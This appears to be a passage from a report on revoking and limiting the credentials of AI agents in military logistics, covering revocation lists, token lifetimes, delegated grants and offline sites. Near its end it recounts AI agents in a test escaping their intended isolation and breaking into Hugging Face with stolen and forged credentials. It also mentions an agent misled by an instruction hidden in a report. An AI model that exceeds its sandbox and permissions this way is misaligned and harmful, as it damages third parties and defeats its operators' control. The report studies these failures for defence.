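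The request should also give the approver enough information to judge it. Zhou and Zhang recommend that it explain what additional access the agent would get and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. Ortiz might approve "Allow access to maintenance database?" without thinking, whereas "Read the repair status of four tankers until 06:00, because two may be out of service" gives her a reason to agree and a limit to check. Zhou and Zhang also suggest reusing an approval for related operations while its conditions still hold. If Site B receives fuel from another unit at midnight, Ortiz's approval for the 02:14 booking no longer fits the situation, and the booking service needs a way to detect this.

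## How is an agent's access revoked, and how quickly?

Revocation means ending a credential or permission before it expires. Suppose that at 02:10 on Wednesday, an analyst finds that an instruction hidden in a consumption report has misled the planning agent in the fuel example. The duty officer wants to cut off the planning agent at once. But the transport agent received its job on Tuesday evening and will request four tankers in four minutes.

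### Four ways to cut off an agent

The duty officer could revoke the planning agent's certificate, invalidate its token for the stock database, remove its permission to read stock levels, or stop its process on the server. People often call all four "revoking access", but any one of them alone leaves something working.

| Action taken alone | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the certificate | New connections to services that check for revocation | The agent keeps using open connections and any bearer tokens it holds |
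| Invalidate the token | Requests with that token, at services that check with the issuer | The agent logs in with its certificate and gets another token |
| Remove the permission | Stock queries, at services that look up permissions each time | The agent uses its other permissions, or an old token that still lists this one |
| Stop the process | Work by that copy of the agent | The platform restarts the agent, or a thief logs in with a copy of its key |

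None of these would reliably stop the 02:14 booking, because the transport agent has its own certificate and process. The officer would have to revoke the grant that the planning agent passed on, and the revocation would have to reach the authorization server before the transport agent exchanged its token.

Software for running agents often has weak stop controls. *Airlock* (2026) compared several systems, including Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which agents give each other tasks. An A2A operator has to cancel tasks one by one, and under the protocol "success is not guaranteed". AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents, can cancel a run, but some tool calls finish before the run stops. CrewAI, another framework, has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps.

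The safest order is probably to block new credentials, then have services refuse the agent and close its connections, and then pause or end its process. If the officer stops the process first, the platform may restart it and give it a new certificate. Pausing the process, unlike ending it, preserves its working memory for investigators.

### Revocation lists and online checks

A certification authority can publish a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the serial numbers of revoked certificates. Services download the list and use it until the next one is due. If the authority publishes once a day, a service may accept a revoked certificate for nearly a day, or longer if a download fails and the service keeps using the old list. Network devices in the US military must check whether certificates have been revoked, according to STIG Viewer (2025), which republishes DISA's security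 requirements.

The Pentagon's revocation lists have long been too big for this to work well. ESJ's *Scale is Everything for Pentagons Digital Security* (2005) quoted a description of the list as having reached "a massive unusable size". DISA's undated help page, *DoD PKI Management Help*, put the combined lists of 49 authorities at more than 231 megabytes, which would take about eight hours to download over a 64-kilobit-per-second radio link. Agents could make the lists longer. At roughly 40 bytes an entry, revoking the 50,000 certificates in the reference design's cloud example would add two megabytes until the certificates expired.

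DISA recommends the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) instead. The service queries a server called a responder about one certificate and gets a short reply. But the responder gets its information from the revocation lists, so its reply may be no more recent than they are. The service needs a rule for when the responder doesn't reply, because accepting the certificate anyway lets an intruder defeat the check by blocking the responder, while refusing it locks out every legitimate agent during an outage.

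### Ending a token early

A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer, which makes the token hard to cancel. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a blog post on research by the security firm ERNW, gives an example from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. Disabling a stolen account and revoking its sessions prevents the account from getting new tokens, but a token the thief already holds may work for up to 90 minutes.

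*OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized token introspection, in which a service queries the issuer to check whether a token is still active and what it allows. If the service does this for every request, revocation takes effect at the next request. But if 100,000 agents each made a request every 12 seconds, the issuer would receive about 8,300 queries a second, and services could not check any token during an issuer outage. Services can query less often by reusing each answer for a minute, but a revoked token may then keep working for up to a minute.

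Microsoft considers a check on every call to be too much overhead, so Entra doesn't offer introspection. OAuth also has a standard request for revoking a token, but it goes only to the issuer. Insinuator points out that this request has no effect on a service that never contacts the issuer.

Short-lived tokens let access be revoked without notifying the services. The issuer stops renewing the agent's token, and access ends when the last one expires. The drawback is that agents can't work for long without the issuer. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for people's tokens, and its *Continuous access evaluation* reports that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". The reliability problem applies to agents too, although frequent logins don't annoy them.

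Long jobs can also outlast short-lived access tokens, as South notes. An agent may therefore hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. Unless the administrator cancels the refresh token as well, the agent can replace an expired access token within seconds.

### Pushed security signals

An issuer can also notify services as soon as something changes. The OpenID Foundation has approved a common format for these messages, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), as a final specification (Help Net Security, *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*). *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for a revoked session, a revoked certificate, a change to the facts in a token and a change in risk level. The format covers "human or robotic users", so an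 issuer could send a message about the planning agent. The stock database would still have to subscribe to the messages and act on them.

Searches found no published measurements of how quickly a US military network cuts off a credential, whether a person or an agent holds it. The public figures are deadlines for routine changes, such as 24 hours to disable a departing person's account, and are of little use for estimating how quickly access is revoked in an emergency. Some of the best public measurements come from Microsoft's cloud, which uses its own version of CAEP.

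Microsoft warns that critical events, such as disabling an account, may not take effect for up to 15 minutes. Changes to group membership or access policy may take up to a day. The ERNW team tested four Microsoft services with eight kinds of event, three times each. SharePoint and Teams mostly cut off access in 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange Online often took up to five minutes. Three measurements are too few to establish a worst case.

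Only 33 of the 740 services that the team could check supported these signals. Even at those services, software gets a revocable token only if it requests one, so a thief with a stolen refresh token may be able to request an ordinary token instead. Microsoft also lets some revocable tokens last up to 28 hours, because it relies on the signals to end access. Only seven of the 33 services issued tokens that long, but they give a thief who triggers no signal far more time. Removing a role isn't among the events documented as triggering a signal, so if the duty officer took away one of the planning agent's roles, an existing token might keep working until it expired.

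In its cloud for the Defense Department, Microsoft lists the feature only for Exchange Online, the slowest service in the tests. The feature can also apply to software identities. *Continuous Access Evaluation*, documentation from the identity software vendor SailPoint, describes a connector whose long-running operations fail partway through if an administrator disables the connector's own identity.

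### When a message arrives but access continues

An agent can keep its access even after a revocation is successfully delivered. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a system in which eight gateways checked tool calls and two receivers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. The team then blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. That receiver still accepted and stored the revocation, so the issuer's records showed a delivery. But in each of 30 rounds, its four gateways allowed all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The team chose how to divide the calls, so the proportion doesn't indicate how common such faults are.

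In another test, the agent chose its own actions. In 20 runs where the revocation reached the gateways, the agent went on to try 31 calls, and all of them failed. In 20 runs where the revocation didn't reach them, the agent went on to make 344 calls and changed files or databases 145 times.

Liu and colleagues propose that an issuer call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the change and separate checks have found no forbidden effects for a set period. For the brigade, the stock database and the booking service would each have to report to the duty officer. This wouldn't cover a service that nobody had listed.

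They also simulated ten ways of distributing revocations with a fifth of the gateways cut off from normal updates. Checking every request, and refusing it when no answer came, blocked about a fifth of legitimate use. Only two approaches met all the team's requirements. Sending messages directly, with an independent backup route, let through 0.9 forbidden calls per gateway, compared with about 51 when gateways checked a shared log every ten seconds. When half the gateways were cut off, the backup route exceeded the team's message limit.

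### The exposure window in numbers

The exposure window is the time between a credential's compromise and the moment the last service stops accepting it. For a stolen bearer token, it is the shorter of two times:

exposure window = min(time left on the token, time to detect the theft + time to revoke the token everywhere)

The maximum number of requests the thief could make is the length of the window multiplied by the thief's request rate. The table assumes that the thief makes 10 requests a second and that nobody revokes the token.

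| Token lifetime | Most requests by a thief | Renewals a second for 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 1,008,000 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 28 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 333 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 1,667 |

The middle column is also calculated for a thief who gets the token as soon as the server issues it, can't renew it, and faces no limit on requests. A thief who stole it at a random moment would have half as long on average. The last column is calculated for agents that each have one token, renew it exactly when it expires, and renew at different times. If each agent needed separate tokens for five services and renewed them halfway through their lifetimes, five-minute tokens would require about 3,300 renewals a second. After an outage, many agents might request tokens at once.

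Cutting a credential's lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces the number of requests a thief can make with it by 92 percent, but requires 12 times as many renewals. A few ordinary servers could handle the resulting 333 renewals a second, so the shorter lifetime is usually better for agents on a reliable network.

If staff detect the theft of a token after ten minutes and the last service enforces the revocation five minutes later, the thief can make 9,000 requests, whether the token lasts one hour or 28 hours. Revocation doesn't help with a five-minute token because it expires before anyone notices the theft.

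If the thief has the agent's private key and can renew the token, access lasts until staff stop the renewals and the last token expires. Suppose that staff take ten minutes to do this, services don't check for revocation, and the thief sends ten requests a second. With five-minute tokens, the thief has up to 15 minutes, or 9,000 requests. With one-hour tokens, the thief has up to 70 minutes, or 42,000. The number of requests is only a rough guide to the harm, since one query might copy the whole stock table.

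Faster detection helps in either case. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a system that planted fake credentials and revoked any agent that used one. Three attacking agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the system served them the fake credentials. The system refused their next 58 requests, while other agents kept working because each had its own identity. But in another run, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key used a fake one it found and lost its access. An automatic trap like this could stop the fuel planning because of one odd choice by the agent.

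### When one grant in a chain ends

ATARC recommends that revoking access "must cascade instantly through the chain" of agents. The delays above make instant revocation impossible, and an automatic cascade can cut off the wrong agents. Suppose Lieutenant Shaw has separately authorized the transport agent to reserve tankers. If Captain Ortiz's grant to the planning agent ends, the transport agent should lose the authority that came from Ortiz but keep what came from Shaw.

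Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access. VERA treats each grant as an arrow from one principal to another. An agent is authorized if at least one unbroken chain of valid grants leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as Ortiz or Shaw. If G is the set of all grants, e is the grant that ends, and reach(G) is the set of agents that such chains lead to, then

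agents that lose access = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

The backslash means "without". An agent loses access only if every chain leading to it includes the grant that ended. In the table, the transport agent has also passed its authority to a helper.

| Grant that ends | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|
| Ortiz to planning agent | Planning agent |
| Planning agent to transport agent | None |
| Shaw to transport agent | None |
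| Both grants to transport agent | Transport agent and its helper |

The last row shows why a system has to consider simultaneous revocations together. If it processed them separately and combined the results, it would not cut off any agents. In simulations with about 40,000 groups of two to four revocations, this method missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases.

The team compared VERA with simpler methods on 1,960 revocations, using records from test workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A result counted as correct if it matched VERA's own rule, so the comparison measures how often the other methods depart from that rule. Cutting off every agent further down the chain matched it in 35.7 percent of cases. This method also cut off the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where that agent had a second valid grant. Revoking access only within one organization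 matched the rule in 49 percent of cases, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have affected another organization. An Army system that revoked only Army agents would likewise miss an Air Force agent that had received its authority from one of them.

Calculating which agents lose access took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and verifying the signed evidence took about half a second. The workflows were controlled tests, so the results don't show how often real agents share grants. VERA also assumes that any one valid grant is enough for an agent to keep access. A supply order that needs two officers' approval should stop when either officer withdraws, so it needs a different rule.

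A grant that remains after a revocation must also cover the work that continues. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires a system to move ongoing work explicitly to another grant that is sufficient by itself. If Shaw authorized reservations only for the battalion's own deliveries, the transport agent can't use that grant to finish Ortiz's job. Without this check, the agent could continue the job Ortiz had canceled just because it still had permission for other work.

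VERA specifies who should lose access but doesn't deliver the revocation message. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating how many actions may still get through by adding the delivery delay to the time services keep old decisions, then multiplying by the request rate. At 10 requests a second, with a one-minute delay and decisions kept for five minutes, the estimate is 3,600 actions.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, which avoid part of this problem. An agent's credentials stay valid only while its parent agent keeps proving that it is running. If the planning agent stopped, its helpers would soon lose access without a separate order to each one. But a crash of the planning agent would have the same effect, so one software fault could halt work at all three fuel sites.

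### Queued actions, cached data and copies

Work the planning agent has already submitted may continue even if every service refuses the agent. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an administrator cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit, but a message is already in a queue, and another program later uses it to turn a reservation into a completed action. In the fuel example, a queued booking could still take four tankers out of the pool after the planning agent stops.

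One proposed way to revoke an agent's access has two steps. The issuer first ends the old authority so that nobody can create new grants under it. Each service then installs a "fence", a check at the point where an action takes effect, which rejects anything that relies on the old authority. In simulated tests, services accepted a late action in two runs that only canceled the task and in one that only ended the authority at the issuer. They rejected it in all four runs with a fence. Actions that a service accepted before its fence was in place still count, and someone has to find and record them.

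Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has gone:

- **Data the agent hasn't read.** Removing the permission stops the query, as long as the database enforces the change.
- **Data the agent has read.** Site B's stock level may remain in the agent's working memory, its notes or a summary it sent to someone else. Limiting its use requires controls on those copies.
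- **A request the agent has submitted.** The booking service has to cancel it, because revoking the agent's credential doesn't.
- **Information someone has received.** Nobody can take back what a recipient already knows.

If the connection fails during the 02:14 booking, revoking the grant prevents a second attempt, but the brigade still won't know whether the first one succeeded. It should treat the four tankers as possibly reserved until the booking service confirms what happened. Zhu and Wang's system similarly reports "indeterminate" when evidence is missing and never treats a missing reply as success.

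Copies of the agent may survive as well. Stopping one copy does not stop another that shares its key. Restoring a server from Monday's backup could bring back a planning agent that staff removed on Wednesday, along with its old instructions and any long-lived keys. The issuing system therefore has to check each restarted agent against the current registry, and staff must not restore the registry from the same backup without checking it.

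### Agents that nobody turned off

An agent can also keep its access because no one decides to revoke it. *Identity-Centric Warfare*, by Rosario, a Marine Corps officer who works on identity management, describes a military staff whose workflow agent received broad roles while it was a prototype. Nobody removed them, and months later a compromised input led the agent to misuse them during an urgent supply action. This is a vignette, so it isn't evidence of how often such failures happen, but people have long kept permissions they no longer need.

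An abandoned agent could keep its access for years, even with one-hour certificates, if they renew automatically. Pushed signals don't help either unless an event triggers one.

Reviewing the first 103,000 agents on GenAI.mil by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 8,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. A reviewer may also approve an unfamiliar agent because removing it could break something.

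It would be easier to make every grant expire unless its sponsor renews it. The planning agent's access could end after its 72-hour task, while an agent that runs continuously might need renewal every month. The registry should also alert someone when a sponsor changes posts, and suspend the agent if no new sponsor accepts it by a deadline. Suspending an agent before deleting it gives anyone who still depends on it a chance to object.

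Staff can look for abandoned agents by checking which ones haven't made a request in 30 days. But an abandoned agent may still query a database every hour, so staff would also have to check whether anyone still reads what each agent produces.

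## What happens when the network is cut or a device is captured?

A unit with no connection can't receive revocation messages, and its agents can't renew their certificates. Field units lose contact so often that the US military has an abbreviation for these conditions, DDIL (denied, disconnected, intermittent or limited bandwidth). An enemy may jam a link, hills may block it, or a commander may order radio silence to hide the unit's position. Uncrewed vehicles can travel out of radio range with nobody aboard to log them back in. *Which certificate revocation mechanism for the Maritime Sector?* (2021), a blog post from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, notes that ships may spend a long time at sea with little or no connection to land, and recommends that they be able to store certificates locally.

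A link can also fail in only one direction. Jormakka and Jormakka's *Revocation of User Certificates in a Military Ad Hoc Network* describes a scheme for a brigade headquarters' wireless network, where jamming or uneven signal strength may leave a unit able to receive but not send. Such a unit can't complete a TLS handshake, which needs messages both ways, but it could still receive a signed revocation list by broadcast.

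### Which steps fail

An agent cannot reach a service on the other side of a network cut, whatever credentials it holds. The table covers the case where an agent and a service can reach each other but not the central identity service.

| Step | What it needs from outside | What happens when the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing a certificate | The certification authority | New agents and helpers can't start work |
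| Renewing a certificate | The certification authority | Agents stop when their current certificates expire |
| Checking a signature | Nothing, if the service has stored the root keys | This still works |
| Checking for revocation | A recent list or an online responder | The service has to accept old information or refuse everyone |
| Exchanging a token | The authorization server | Agents can't pass on a job or get access to another service |
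| Looking up attributes | Personnel records and the agent registry | The service decides on old facts |

Reporting a lost device also becomes difficult when the network is cut. If the unit that lost it can't reach the authority, the authority won't know to revoke the device's certificate.

### What military rules allow

The Department of Defense's 2024 access instruction covers this situation in one sentence (paragraph 4.4.c), which says that systems that are "operationally constrained" and can't use network-based access control must use compensating controls, such as physical access controls, personnel controls or localized access control. The paragraph doesn't define "operationally constrained" or limit how long a system may rely on these substitutes. It also doesn't exempt a unit from the other rules, because the instruction explicitly covers operational networks with no connection to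 the department's main network.

Physical controls work better for people than for agents. A guard can keep strangers out of a command vehicle but can't tell which program on the server inside is requesting stock levels. Vetting the crew doesn't show whether the software can be trusted. Of the three examples, only localized access control, in which a computer at the site checks each request, can tell agents apart.

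The instruction's deadlines also allow for delayed notice. In high-risk cases, such as unauthorized use, system owners normally have at most two business days to remove access. If the owner of a system outside the central identity service learns of a revocation more than two days late, the owner has one business day from the notice. A unit could therefore comply even if a revoked agent had kept working through a three-day outage. The rule for emergency accounts is stricter, as a designated supervisor must approve their use in advance or within eight hours. During a long outage, that supervisor has to be with the unit.

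The Department of Defense's 2020 reference design lets disconnected systems either run their own identity services or run local services that periodically copy data from the central ones. If a mission doesn't use the central services, its owner is responsible for checking identities, issuing and revoking credentials, managing permissions and keeping logs. The department's August 2025 memo also requires any local identity system on the Secret network to federate with the central one, which a unit can do only while connected.

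### Offline for 72 hours

In a variation on the fuel example, the supply detachment at Site B loses its satellite link at 18:00 on Tuesday and gets it back at 18:00 on Friday. A small server at the site holds a copy of its stock records and runs several agents. Each of the detachment's six trucks has a tablet with a delivery agent, which reaches the server by local radio. At 22:00 on Tuesday, the enemy captures a truck with its tablet still running.

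Suppose the central service issues one-hour certificates and the agents renew them halfway through. When the link fails, each agent's certificate has 30 to 60 minutes left. All the agents have stopped by 19:00, and the staff plan fuel deliveries by hand for the next three days. The tablet's certificate expired at least three hours before the capture, so the enemy can't use it to open new connections. However, this design lets an enemy turn off the site's agents by jamming one link for an hour.

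With 72-hour certificates, the agents can keep working, but for how long depends on when they last renewed:

time left offline = certificate lifetime − time since last renewal

Suppose a unit's agents hold 72-hour certificates and the network is cut at 18:00 on Tuesday. If the agents renew every hour, each has at least 71 hours left and can work until at least 17:00 on Friday. If they renew only halfway through a certificate's life, an agent that was about to renew has 36 hours left and stops at 06:00 on Thursday. A unit that wants to guarantee 72 hours of work after a cut therefore needs certificates that last slightly longer than 72 hours, or much longer if agents renew infrequently.

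The longer lifetime also means that, with hourly renewal, the captured tablet's certificate stays valid for 67 to 68 hours after the capture. Headquarters could revoke it if someone reported the loss by another route, but Site B's server wouldn't receive the revocation until Friday evening. A device captured just after renewing could stay trusted for the full three days.

### Designs between the two extremes

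The next table applies four compromises to the same case. All but the local issuer assume 72-hour certificates renewed every hour.

| Design | How long Site B's agents work | How long Site B trusts the captured tablet | Who could abuse the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local issuing authority | All 72 hours | Up to an hour after staff remove it from the local registry | Anyone who controls the issuer |
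| Cached revocation list with a 48-hour age limit | 24 to 48 hours | 20 to 44 hours | An enemy who blocks new lists |
| Permissions that narrow over time | About 71 hours, with less access each day | Up to 68 hours, with less access each day | Anyone who can fake contact with headquarters |
| Removal by several local users | About 71 hours | Until enough users report it | Anyone who controls enough users' devices |

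DISA's solution for tactical sites is a local copy of the identity provider, the service that authenticates users. In GovCIO Media's *DISA Boosts ICAM to Enhance Zero Trust*, Brian Hermann, who leads the agency's cybersecurity work, says that a disconnected site can work from the data it last synchronized. That is enough to log in people who already have smart cards. To renew agents' certificates, the site also needs a local issuing authority to sign them, such as its own SPIRE server.

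Site B could then keep using one-hour certificates and remove a captured tablet without outside help. It would need protected hardware, electricity and someone who could run the issuer under fire. The issuer would be a more valuable target than any tablet, because whoever controlled it could create new agents. Headquarters can limit the damage by certifying the issuer for Site B names only, and for perhaps a week at a time. If the enemy captured the issuer, other units would have to stop trusting all of Site B's agents, including the genuine ones.

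Jormakka and Jormakka let the certification authority transfer its powers to a trusted user in the field. Compromising this person would be disastrous, but they accept that risk because an operation already depends heavily on its commanders. The argument is less convincing for an unattended server that signs requests automatically.

DISA publishes its certificate revocation lists once a day and advises organizations to store copies locally. Site B's copy could therefore be almost a day old when the link fails and four days old when it returns. With a 48-hour limit on the list's age, the server would start refusing every certificate between 24 and 48 hours into the outage. The stored list would never include the captured tablet, because it covers only devices reported before the link failed and the enemy took the tablet afterward.

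Smaller lists help a unit get an update through a brief or slow connection. A report by the Norwegian defense research institute, FFI (2010), covered several ways to save bandwidth, including sending only the changes to a list. *MiniCRL Model*, documentation from the vendor HID Global, describes field servers that import compressed lists and answer status checks locally. Jormakka and Jormakka use one bit for each user, so a message covering about 60 people takes 12 bytes before signing, though a post-quantum signature would be hundreds of times that size. Their format requires the group's membership to be known when the operation starts, so it would not suit agents that create helpers unless the list covered only the parent agents.

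**Permissions can narrow over time.** Site B's server could let delivery agents work normally for the first six hours. After that, a person at the site might have to confirm each booking, and after 24 hours the agents might only be able to read the site's own stock levels. Jormakka and Jormakka propose a simpler version called partial authentication. Two parties can still communicate if either lacks the latest revocation list, but only through certain message types and services. They mark their traffic so that any device relaying it can offer them a newer list if it has one.

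Someone has to choose the schedule in advance, and it may suit the security staff better than the mission. A site that has been cut off for two days may need its agents more than it did on the first evening. The server also needs a trustworthy clock. The server should restart the schedule only when it receives a new signed message from headquarters. Otherwise, an enemy could restore the tablet's full access by replaying an old message.

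**Approval by several local users.** In Jormakka and Jormakka's scheme, any user can send a "doubt" message about another user's certificate. Each device keeps a trust score for that certificate and lowers it once for each user who reports a doubt. When the score reaches zero, the device stops accepting the certificate. This takes doubts from perhaps two to five users, so one mistaken or malicious user can't exclude a colleague. The authority or its deputy can restore the score.

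The scheme takes up people's time when they are busy, and a two-person truck crew couldn't meet a threshold of three. Devices that miss a message may also differ from the others in whom they trust. Jormakka and Jormakka assess these defenses by reasoning about each attack and don't measure how often one would succeed.

Agents shouldn't get their own votes, because an attacker who took over a server with five agents could then vote out anyone on the network. Under another proposal, a user who revokes someone else's certificate also gives up their own. Jormakka and Jormakka reject this because it would leave a soldier unable to communicate. An attacker who could create helpers could also exploit it, since the attacker would lose little by sacrificing them.

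A local issuer with one-hour certificates is probably the best basis for Site B, because it keeps the agents working and makes a captured tablet useless fairly soon. Requiring two people to approve any new type of agent would make the issuer harder to abuse. The trucks would still need a fallback when they drive out of the issuer's range, and narrowing permissions would suit them better than a long-lived certificate with full access.

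### What the enemy gets with the device

Breaking Defense's *Army picks Akamai for prototype battlefield zero trust project* (2024) describes the danger of an enemy capturing a soldier's radio, phone or "tablet full of battle plans". An agent on the tablet makes it easier to exploit, because the captor can ask in ordinary language when the next convoy leaves, without knowing which database holds the answer or how to query it.

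**Tamper-resistant hardware.** A security chip makes it difficult to copy the tablet's private key, but the captor can still use the key through the tablet. Jormakka and Jormakka also mention that an attacker may be able to remove the lock on a smart card by applying a suitable voltage. They reject designs that rely on a second key on a USB stick, because an enemy who captures a soldier usually captures everything the soldier is carrying. Their policy is to revoke every certificate on a lost card.

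A person's smart card locks again when the device loses power, but an agent that restarts by itself needs no PIN, so it may start running again when someone switches the tablet off and on. The detachment could require the driver to unlock the key after each restart, but this would not work for an uncrewed vehicle, which has no one aboard to unlock it.

If each tablet has its own key, staff can exclude the captured one without cutting off the other five. They would have to register each tablet and track who has it, which takes more work than copying one setup to all six.

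A command to erase a captured tablet remotely works only if the tablet receives it. A captor can prevent that by switching off the radio or putting the tablet in a metal box. The tablet could instead erase its own keys if no user confirmed being present for, say, four hours. That would protect the data without a connection, but a driver who fell asleep could lose a working tablet. If tablets erased their keys after too long without contact with headquarters, prolonged jamming would erase every tablet in the detachment. Anyone who gained control of the erase command could also erase them all.

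These measures do little in the first minutes after the capture if the tablet is unlocked. The enemy can read the screen and use open connections. If they can get past the operating system, they can also copy tokens and decrypted files from memory. The agent's notes may reveal plans that no single record contains. The enemy could also send false delivery reports to make Site B's stocks appear higher than they are.

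An enemy may even be able to use a captured device to learn whether anyone has noticed its loss. Jormakka and Jormakka point out that an enemy who can check revocations learns which losses the other side knows about. They require users to authenticate before checking, but a captured tablet that Site B still trusts would be able to authenticate.

The most reliable protection is to keep less data on the device. A delivery agent needs its own route and cargo but not the stock levels at the other two sites. Closing idle connections and asking the driver to log in again every few hours would also give the enemy less time to use a captured device. An uncrewed truck has no driver to log in, so it should carry even less data and have narrower permissions.

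### Reconnecting

When the link returns on Friday, Site B and headquarters have three days of separate records. Akamai, an Army contractor, advertises that its local identity providers automatically resynchronize with the central service. Copying the missing records is easier than deciding what to do when the two sets conflict.

The order matters. One reasonable sequence would be:

1. Site B downloads and applies headquarters' revocations before its agents contact any outside service.
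2. Site B reports the captured tablet and any identities that its local issuer created, and headquarters checks them before accepting them.
3. Site B uploads its logs, keeping the original entries and marking those from the outage.
4. The remaining agents renew their credentials and return to their normal permissions.

If headquarters revoked an agent on Wednesday and Site B, cut off by the outage, renewed the agent's certificate on Thursday, the revocation should take precedence. A system that kept the newer record would restore the agent's access. Revocation doesn't undo what the agent did during the outage, so staff have to review those actions, and the log should show that Site B couldn't have known about the revocation.

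Two sides can together exceed a shared limit even when each follows it. Suppose Captain Ortiz's four-tanker limit applied to the whole job. Site B's agents reserved four local tankers while headquarters' agents reserved another four, and neither side could see the other's bookings. No rule for merging records can undo trips already made. Headquarters could have prevented this by allotting each side two tankers before the link failed, but then one side might run short while the other had tankers to spare.

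Timestamps may not show which event happened first, because device clocks drift apart without a common time source. If each device also numbers its log entries, investigators can at least recover the order of events on that device and notice missing entries.

The same agent may also have two names, one from headquarters and one from Site B. In the Department of Defense's reference design, software flags possible duplicates and a human decides whether to merge them. The design was written mainly with people in mind. If one copy of an agent ran at headquarters while another ran at Site B, merging their identities could prevent investigators from telling which copy made each booking.

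In 2020 the design reported that many systems in DDIL conditions used group logins that nobody could trace to centrally managed identities. Some field logs therefore don't show who acted, and nobody can recover the names after reconnection because the systems never recorded them.

### Trials in the field

The Army has been trying to bring identity services to field units since at least 2023, when its zero trust director said pilots with some tactical formations were in their "beginning stages". One aim was to replace the Common Access Card in the field with something faster. *OTA contract award moves Army closer to Zero Trust network security* (Walker, 2024) reports that the Army gave Akamai a contract on April 4, 2024, to develop prototypes of Tactical ICAM (T-ICAM). The Army planned field assessments that fiscal year and expected a larger rollout within 12 to 18 months, between April and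 October 2025.

In August 2025, T-ICAM was still in demonstrations. Jack Wilson, an Army program manager, said that an operational unit was testing it during live exercises, including in DDIL conditions. He didn't name the unit or give results. His comments appeared in Federal News Network's *Army expands ICAM capabilities to the tactical edge* (2025), an article sponsored by the identity company Okta. As an example of the old practice, Wilson described a system with its username and password taped to the screen.

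Other trials have produced similarly limited evidence:

- **Indo-Pacific Command, July 2025.** A proof of concept used a forward computing node with identity services to show a commander a shared picture of operations, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025).
- **The TIDES exercise.** The contractor GDIT disconnected its equipment from a 5G network and reported that it could still make data-sharing decisions without the central service. GDIT's *From Data to Dominance* is the company's own account.
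- **Ivy Mass, April and May 2026.** Army engineers simulated jamming and poor connections on the 4th Infantry Division's new command network, according to the U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat*. They were assessing the vulnerabilities of the whole network, so this is only indirect evidence about its identity services.

These accounts don't give the figures needed to compare designs, such as how long users kept their access offline, how quickly a unit excluded a captured device or how many records conflicted afterward. Hermann acknowledged in AFCEA's *DISA To Federate ICAM Instances Across the DoD and Military* that "federation doesn't always survive the tactical challenge". DISA was still looking for help with identity services for DDIL conditions in May 2026, according to a notice summarized by Govly (2026). The replacement identity system Mitchell described would run in the cloud,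 which a disconnected unit can't reach, so units would still need good local copies.

None of the public accounts describes giving an AI agent an identity. Walker says that T-ICAM covers "users, devices, applications and services", so it could probably cover agents too. In the Federal News Network article, Army officials discuss AI only as a tool for identity management tasks, such as spotting unusual user behavior. A trial with agents would also have to test whether a server in a truck could issue and revoke certificates for helpers that run for less than a minute.

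## What can go wrong when an agent holds valid access?

Valid access can do harm even when the network is working normally and no enemy has captured a tablet. A thief may copy the planning agent's credential, or someone may mislead the agent itself through the text it reads. The agent may also do more than Captain Ortiz intended, with no enemy involved. In each case the credential is genuine and passes the stock database's identity checks, so other controls have to limit the damage.

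### Stolen and imitated credentials

Someone who steals the planning agent's credential can send requests from an ordinary program, bypassing any training or instructions that would make the agent's model refuse a harmful request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners add that alarms may miss a thief who behaves much as the agent normally would.

A stolen credential is more useful to a thief the longer it stays valid. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), written by members of a working group, describes production systems where agents' stored tokens last four months, about 35,000 times as long as a five-minute token. It also describes private equity firms whose AI assistants log in to email and document systems as one of the partners. The response gives no figures for how common these practices are, but it calls the sharing of people's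 credentials with agents the most pressing threat to agent systems today.

AI agents carried out one of the best-documented thefts of machine credentials in 2026. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some reached it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

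| Date in July | Access the agents held | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, exposed in a public dataset | One agent confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and shared the credentials with other agents |
| 11 | A credential for Hugging Face's production systems | Another agent used it to get credentials for cloud storage |
| 11–12 | The account token of a production server program | An agent read a further secret with it and obtained an inventory of a server cluster |
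| 12 | Material that Hugging Face used to sign tokens | An agent used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file |
| 13 | A key to Hugging Face's source code | An agent changed a private code repository and proposed an edit, which nobody accepted |
| 19 | A signing key for OpenAI's own package store, left behind by earlier agents | Agents running a different model created a new administrator token |

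Altogether, the agents ran their own code on 41 production workers, the server programs that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Proof of possession could have stopped the first step, since the agents had found only the tokens. Short credential lifetimes would have helped too, since the exposed ones still worked when the agents found them. Neither would have helped much once the agents controlled a server and could use its credentials from there.

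Narrow permissions did work in one case. An agent obtained temporary credentials for a production machine and could read that machine's record, but the system denied its requests for broader lists and stored secrets.

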